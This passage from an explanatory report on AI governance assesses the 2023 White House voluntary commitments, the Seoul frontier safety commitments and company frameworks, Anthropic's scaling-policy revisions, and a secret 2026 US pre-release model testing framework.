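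The average score was 52 percent.

| Signed | Scores (percent) |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 |

To score the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, the researchers had to decide what it meant. They required a company to identify such a team explicitly and to publish evidence that the team had enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Neither test appears in the commitments. Google and Inflection passed because they had built trust and safety checks into the steps before a launch and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe failed because, although it had an AI ethics engineering team, Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence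 that it empowered its trust and safety staff. OpenAI also failed. The wording of the commitments is loose enough that a different reader could have set a lower bar and passed most of the 16 companies.

Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, the most of any company. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

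Companies scored highest on watermarking and related methods, averaging 92 percent, but half of them got full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models. This gave each of those companies four indicators, or 13 percentage points, as much as Apple earned in total.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The public text could stay short, with the details in an appendix. They also recommend tailoring promises to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a firm that mostly doesn't develop models to guard model weights. They suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did about each promise and whether they changed anything because of it.

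### How much the scores prove

A zero in the study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. Only commitment 6 required companies to publish anything. The 17 percent score for model weight security is therefore weak evidence of poor security, because a company with excellent defences may not want to describe them to thieves. The researchers accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible.

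Publishing nothing counts against a company most under Commitment 6. In the study's tables, only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published evaluations of severe safety risks for their flagship model. But the scope clause gives some of the other 11 an excuse. The researchers treated Phi-4, a small model, as Microsoft's flagship. It was probably never more powerful than the industry's best models, so Microsoft may not have owed a report on it under the July wording.

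A good score can mislead as well. The researchers relied on companies' own accounts and gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. OpenAI earned every point for red-teaming, but a yes-or-no indicator doesn't distinguish a week of testing from six months of it. According to Transformer, OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

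The study scores Commitment 4 more strictly than its wording requires. The commitment lets a company either set up a new bounty programme or extend an existing one, but the study gives a separate point for each. Adobe arguably kept the promise in full by extending its existing programme to its AI image generator, Firefly, yet it received half the points. The average across all 16 companies was 34 percent. Eight companies had done at least one of the two, so giving full credit for either would raise the average to 50 percent.

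The signing dates only partly explain the scores. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, which is a fair excuse for part of its low score. But the September signatories had more than 15 months, just two fewer than the July group, and they averaged under 45 percent, compared with 69 percent for the July group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six top scorers also all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments.

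The biggest uncertainty is whether the commitments changed what companies did. The package formalised and expanded some measures that major AI firms were already taking, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), and OpenAI had red-teamed GPT-4 before it signed. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway. Measuring the effect would require scores from before July 2023 and scores for companies that never signed. If the signatories had risen from 40 percent to 52 while comparable non-signatories rose from 20 to 30, the commitments could explain about 2 of the 12 points. Nobody has published such a comparison, so the 52 percent score measures only how closely company disclosures matched the promises, and it might have been the same without the commitments.

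### The case for the commitments

Supporters did not expect the commitments to be enough on their own. Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) praised the speed of the approach. Paul Scharre, quoted in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), considered the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation.

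In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) expected the promised tests and reports to produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence against deceptive companies. She also argued that voluntary disclosure avoids a constitutional problem. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a court struck down a Maryland law that required online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because the law compelled them to speak. A law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to the public could fail for the same reason.

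The constitutional point is serious, but it is weaker against rules that require safety testing or confidential reports to a regulator. The hope for FTC evidence depends on companies producing the documents, and the study found that most had not published the most useful ones. Nonnecke also had doubts, and told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded".

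The defenders' best evidence is that the government turned part of a loose promise into a legal duty within about three months, much as they had hoped. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that the order "built on the voluntary commitments". Several signatories also made more detailed promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon executive, called the White House commitments a foundation for work with governments around the world, though Amazon had an obvious interest in praising them.

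Congress never passed the federal legislation that was supposed to follow. The commitments may have taken some pressure off lawmakers, as the bargaining models predict, but a divided Congress is enough to explain why no law passed.

### After January 2025

Donald Trump repealed Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as he had promised, ending its requirement that the companies report their red-team results. The voluntary commitments stayed in place because they had never depended on the order, but the officials who had negotiated them had left.

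After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce did not answer the question and instead sent general statements about responsible AI or working with the government. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought that even if the commitments disappeared, companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the areas covered. His prediction is reassuring about safety, but it also implies that the commitments were not the main reason for the investment.

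In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Many of the practices have continued. Anthropic's page on voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, describes external testing, bug bounties and published safety evaluations. Its entries on those practices cite the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, among others, but not the White House commitments.

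The same page describes a separate framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could argue that this law covers "substantially the same issues" as its promises on testing and reporting, and has therefore ended them. It could equally argue, as Clark's reply implies, that the promises still apply.

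## The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks companies wrote for themselves

Ten months after the first White House commitments, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

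### A fixed date and an open standard

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, lists what a framework has to cover. A company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explain how it will keep risks below them, and describe what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is enough, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

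The British government featured this last promise in its announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The White House text had nothing as firm. But each company sets the thresholds that trigger the promise. One company could decide that a model is intolerable if it would help an amateur make a pathogen that kills ten thousand people, and another could set the threshold at a million. Both would be keeping the agreement, even though the second could release a model that the first would have to withhold. Each company also picks its own tests and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies are supposed to set thresholds that someone could check, but the text doesn't specify who. Other duties, such as consulting governments about the thresholds and considering outside evaluations, apply only "as appropriate", a phrase that appears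 four times.

The commitments also let companies change their "approaches" if they publish their reasons. The text defines those approaches as the ones set out in its eight numbered paragraphs, and the fourth contains the promise not to deploy. On a literal reading, a company could therefore withdraw even that promise by publishing its reasons. The governments may not have intended this, but they gave nobody the authority to reject that reading.

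The governments did not set thresholds themselves. According to the UK government, they aimed to develop proposals with companies and others before the Paris summit. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly says it asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments and whether voluntary ones were enough. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". There was already reason to doubt that voluntary commitments were enough. Four developers had agreed in 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

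### Who published

The agreement named a document and a date, so anyone could count which companies had complied, whereas scoring the White House commitments took 480 separate judgements. Only four companies had published frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the week before the Paris summit. xAI met the deadline with a draft and finished its framework in August 2025.

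Ten of the 16 original signatories eventually published a safety framework. Four more companies joined after Seoul, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of the four, Magic and Nvidia, also published frameworks. When METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and Minimax had not published one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a document with "safety framework" in its title that covers AI running on its devices. Neither document is clearly what the companies had committed to publish.

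The deadline probably had some effect, since five companies published within about a week of it. Still, eight of the 20 signatories missed it or offered a substitute, and the agreement set no penalty for doing so.

### What assessors found in the frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company finds risks, how it measures them and decides what is acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. A framework scores zero on a criterion it doesn't mention and 25 percent on one it covers partially. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

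Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, G42 at 24, Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. A framework that combined the best existing approach to each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying one another.

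Every company scored below 25 percent on the central request in the Seoul text, which was to define how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Typical frameworks refer to "severe" or "acceptable" risks without a measure of either. Most also soften the promise not to deploy, replacing "commit" with "may consider" or "as appropriate". OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

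Some thresholds depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under a threshold like this, two companies about to release equally dangerous models could each argue that its own was not unique, and neither would cross the threshold. Outsiders would have trouble contesting this, because none of the 12 companies promises to let external evaluators report independently and without suppression.

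Two companies loosened their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In the August version, it says it "may" do so. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds was AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version drops that number and compares progress with "historical rates". The new version also lets the company justify a release on the grounds that competitors' models already pose similar risks. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these revisions, although the Seoul text tells companies to publish their reasons.

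A company can score poorly without having broken its Seoul commitments. SaferAI gives points for having an executive risk officer, for example, which the commitments do not require. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so they do not show whether companies follow them. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests.

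Assessors who look beyond the frameworks rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies' safety practices, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, also places Google DeepMind above Meta in its AI Safety Index, which covers 33 indicators in six areas, including matters outside the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's more explicit written promises on modelling threats and monitoring released models. A company can therefore have a better framework than a rival but a worse safety record, which a regulator relying on frameworks alone would miss.

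### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Within days, it opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch. Google published a brief card 22 days after release and added a 17-page document on specific evaluations on 28 April. TIME reported that the document mentioned external testers without naming them.

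That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the head of Google DeepMind. They argued that a model has been deployed once anyone can use it, whatever Google calls the release. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) reports that a Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul.

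PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, made two accusations in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The milder one was that Google violated the "spirit" of the first paragraph, which requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Doshi had said that Google did this, and the paragraph sets no date for publishing the results. It also says companies "should" consider external evaluations, again "as appropriate". Google later told TIME that it gave the model to Britain's AI Security Institute, the renamed Safety Institute, only after release. That is poor practice for a model of this importance, but the Seoul text doesn't require a government test before release. Even if an experimental release counts as deployment, Google did not clearly break the first paragraph.

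PauseAI had a better case under the eighth paragraph, which commits companies to explaining "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their models. In April Fortune asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the company's statement didn't answer the question. In August, when the public had been using the model for five months, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute and several outside groups, including Apollo Research. But the eighth paragraph has no deadline either, and it doesn't specify whether a company must give an explanation for each model or only describe in general how it works with outsiders. Google may therefore have broken the commitment, complied late, or done more than the text required.

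The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as public availability, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their tests. Meeting these requests would have filled the gaps that made the dispute hard to settle. Even then, nobody would have had the job of settling it, because the Seoul text doesn't appoint anyone to do so.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying the model was "not a frontier model", since its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul commitments cover only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so OpenAI's position was defensible under the text, even though many people would use GPT-4.1.

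### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Eight months before Seoul, Anthropic had made a more exact promise than any of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. More dangerous abilities put a model at a higher level, which required stronger safeguards. A model would reach the third level, for example, if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication.

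In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 submission to the British government, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The wording changed considerably over the next two and a half years. The table compares the original with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and the February 2026 revision.

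| Version | Key wording | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards lag | Another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same risk |
| May 2025 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if competitors lacked equivalent ones and its own added risk was small |
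| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Anthropic must delay only if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |

An exact deadline had already caused Anthropic some embarrassment in October 2024, when it admitted on its policy page that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month limit. It extended the limit to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The argument is reasonable and the lapse was trivial. The lapse came to light because Anthropic checked itself against a specific number, which it could not have done if the policy had only promised to evaluate models "regularly".

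The 2026 conditions don't cover the situation that seems most likely. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each close to a model that could double the pace of AI progress, and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no significant lead, and not all of its competitors are safe, so the policy doesn't require it to wait. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have had that freedom without a policy.

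Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that newer models appeared before the results did. Second, the federal government had turned toward competitiveness, and Anthropic's evidence had not persuaded it to regulate. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

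Anthropic adds in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the free-riding problem again, and the argument is serious. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen", and it had competitors in 2023 too, when it refused to use their models as an excuse. Ambiguous tests are a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic says it responded to them by applying the stricter safeguards. The biggest change since 2023 was probably that binding rules for all developers had become less likely. The bargaining models predict weaker voluntary promises in that case.

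Anthropic made other parts of the policy more definite. It must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, an external reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the choice of reviewers. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic takes than they did under the old policy, but have less basis for saying that it must stop.

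Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some said that no AI company's safety commitments deserved any trust. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company said in 2023 that its policy would change over time, and that it revised its promise before reaching the levels at which it expected to be unable to comply. This makes the revision a withdrawal rather than a clear breach, but it also shows a weakness in all such promises. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until the company would have to pause, so a company that can rewrite the promise just before then may never have to make one.

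Anthropic's reputation suffered. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scaled back its safety commitments because of competitive pressure, an account that Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong. He wrote that many observers now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would much interfere with its business plans. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

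The criticism fell on Anthropic, whose framework SaferAI had rated highest in its May 2025 version. Anthropic had to retreat publicly because its commitment had been specific, as Google did with its promise on AI weapons. A company whose framework says only that it "may consider" pausing can go ahead with a dangerous model without revising the framework.

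## The US testing framework whose terms are not public

The United States reviews new frontier models before release under a framework that only the government and a group of AI companies can read. The White House finished the framework around the start of August 2026, and in October it refused to disclose any of the text. By contrast, the Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks that companies published under them are public.

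### From testing agreements to an executive order

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let a federal institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could examine them thoroughly.

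NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that the drafters gave the agreements "the flexibility required" to respond to advances in AI. This is the usual argument for open-ended terms, and a reasonable one in this field, but outsiders can't tell whether the flexibility lets the government add tests or lets a company decline them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

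In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the administration began work on a broader process. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access, and help select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

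The order counts the government's access period of up to 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe it as the period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after the partners receive the model. If the government received a model on 1 March and the partners received it on 31 March, the public might get it in April or in July.

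### What outsiders know about the terms

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that officials went over it the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and describes the text at that meeting as a draft. A government list of records later included a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which supports the official's account.

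Three companies had seen a draft before the deadline. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the administration feedback on it, and according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, they submitted their edits jointly. Nobody has published the edits, so critics worried about regulatory capture can't check what the companies changed.

The five points on which an agreement can be vague also help to sort what is public from what is secret.

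| Point | Public, from the executive order | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Developers can give the government access to covered models and help choose trusted partners | What kind of access they give |
| Standard | The NSA director sets a threshold for cyber ability | The threshold, the tests, and what result would satisfy officials |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of access before trusted partners get the model | When public release can follow |
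| Judge | The NSA director decides which models are covered | Who, if anyone, decides that a model is safe to release |
| Consequence | None | Whether the framework sets one |

A developer outside the meetings can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot look up the tests while designing the model. Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft, but the AI Now Institute reports that only companies taking part will learn the details.

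The threshold in the public part of the framework measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might not be covered. The Congressional Research Service says the review could also miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or the government had too little time to test.

### The reasons for secrecy and the lawsuit

The administration first defended keeping the framework's terms secret as a matter of discretion. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios asked about this in August, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

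Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies on 7 August for the framework's text, list of participants and legal basis. It sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group feared favouritism because the administration had pitted companies against one another and retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) concedes that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions".

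The government responded to the lawsuit in September with 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement. But *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports from the official letter that on 30 October the government withheld everything it had found under the narrower request, 30 records totalling 60 pages. The records are the framework, 28 notices to AI labs about which trusted partners may have a model before release, and a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the framework's legal authority. As of 6 November, the framework was still secret and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

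The government has stronger reasons to keep some of the terms secret than others. Publishing the threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it, and could show foreign governments which hacking abilities worry American officials. The names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a list of who holds a powerful hacking model would be useful to thieves. It is harder to see why the whole framework must be secret, since how long a review lasts, who decides and whether a company can object have little to do with how to break into a computer.

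The government also seems to have changed its account of whether the framework is classified. The official's August remark implied that it was unclassified. In October the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the text later. The government says it can't separate out any part for release.

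### How secret terms differ from loose ones

A promise of "robust controls" is vague to everyone who reads it, including the companies that made it, but a secret agreement may be perfectly clear to its parties. The framework's seven pages might, for example, name a test, set a pass mark and limit each review to ten days.

Outsiders still couldn't tell whether a lab had complied. If a lab released a powerful model without a review, it might have broken the agreement, or the NSA might have decided that the model was below the threshold. The White House commitments are public, so readers can at least argue about what "empowering" a safety team means.

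Favouritism is even harder to detect. If officials clear one lab's model in 10 days and hold a competitor's for 30, the second model may have performed worse in testing, or officials may dislike the company that made it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did.

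The framework's unpublished terms may also be vague. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published five weeks before the framework was complete, argued that even the administration did not seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. The final text may or may not have settled this.

Outsiders need the terms to be published, or an inspector who can read them on their behalf. Clearer wording, the usual remedy for loose terms, would not help people who cannot see the text. A congressional committee with access to classified material could compare how officials treated each company and report whether they had applied the terms evenly, without publishing the tests.

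### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI

The administration intervened in two companies' releases before it finished the voluntary framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic now needed an export licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if the company did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans.

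The administration explained the decision by saying that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and that Anthropic had not responded seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

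On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He wrote that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases". This commitment has no stated test, date or limit. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so he could decide for himself whether Anthropic was doing enough. He withdrew the controls soon afterwards, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly three weeks after losing it.

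OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 broadly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave what Axios described as a green light for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The earliest of the 28 notices about trusted partners is dated 25 June, so officials were already clearing partners more than a month before they had a framework for doing so.

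### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls these arrangements a de facto licensing system. He made the argument more fully in August for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where he works. He argues that the steps together let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, even though no single step created a licence. Anthropic's treatment serves as an implicit threat to any company that might refuse a request. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in June.

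A licensing system normally forbids some activity without permission, lets an official grant that permission, and punishes anyone who goes ahead without it. The order to Anthropic did all of this for foreign users. Unlike most proposals for AI licensing, it applied to one company and came after release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of licensing, an arbitrary decision based on no agreed threshold.

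OpenAI's case is less clear, since the company agreed to a request and no known order forbade the launch. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its best models. Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $20 million and an export order would cost it $300 million. If the company thinks refusing the delay carries a 10 percent chance of an order, refusing has an expected cost of $30 million, so it accepts the delay. A published rule might have shown that an order was unlikely. The administration could carry out its threat with a letter, unlike the legislature in the bargaining models.

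The evidence is weakest for the period since August. The notices about trusted partners continue until 17 September, so the government was still clearing early access after it finished the framework. The notices don't show what would have happened to a lab that refused to take part. If a lab released a covered model without review and suffered no penalty, that would be good evidence against Conner, but outsiders couldn't recognise such a case without knowing which models are covered.

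Defenders of the administration can point to the order's disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", though it adds that the government benchmark could support a mandatory system later. The Center for American Progress sees the action against Anthropic as a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer, but read literally, the disclaimer covers only what that section authorises. Lutnick relied on export law, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have. The disclaimer therefore didn't promise companies that nobody would block their models.

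The legal objection to Conner is stronger. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one that lacked plausible legal backing. Export law may not provide that backing. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users receive answers to their prompts, not the model's weights or code. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis "appears novel and uncertain", and a lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument.

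But a weak legal basis helps a company only if the company is willing to disobey or go to court, and a lawsuit can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. Anthropic withdrew its models and negotiated, so Conner's description fits that episode well. GPT-5.6 seems to have received informal approval before its launch, but it has not been shown that the framework itself works as a licence.

Loose terms usually protect companies because the companies decide what the terms mean. Here the government decides, and it has shown that it can withdraw a product from the market. No public clause entitles a lab to release its model after sharing it for the full 30 days, and the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. An ordinary licence would protect the lab better, since it would normally come with published criteria and a way to appeal.

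PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that the administration's approach had some in the industry yearning for Biden-style regulation. Biden's order had required developers to submit reports, but not to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

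## The one-page White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord.

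Trump posted the accord on his social media site that evening, so it is public, unlike the testing framework his officials had finished eight weeks earlier. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a one-page pact. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages, including one of signatures. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's name for AI, though the term usually means AI that far surpasses humans. On the same day, he signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

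### The months before the signing

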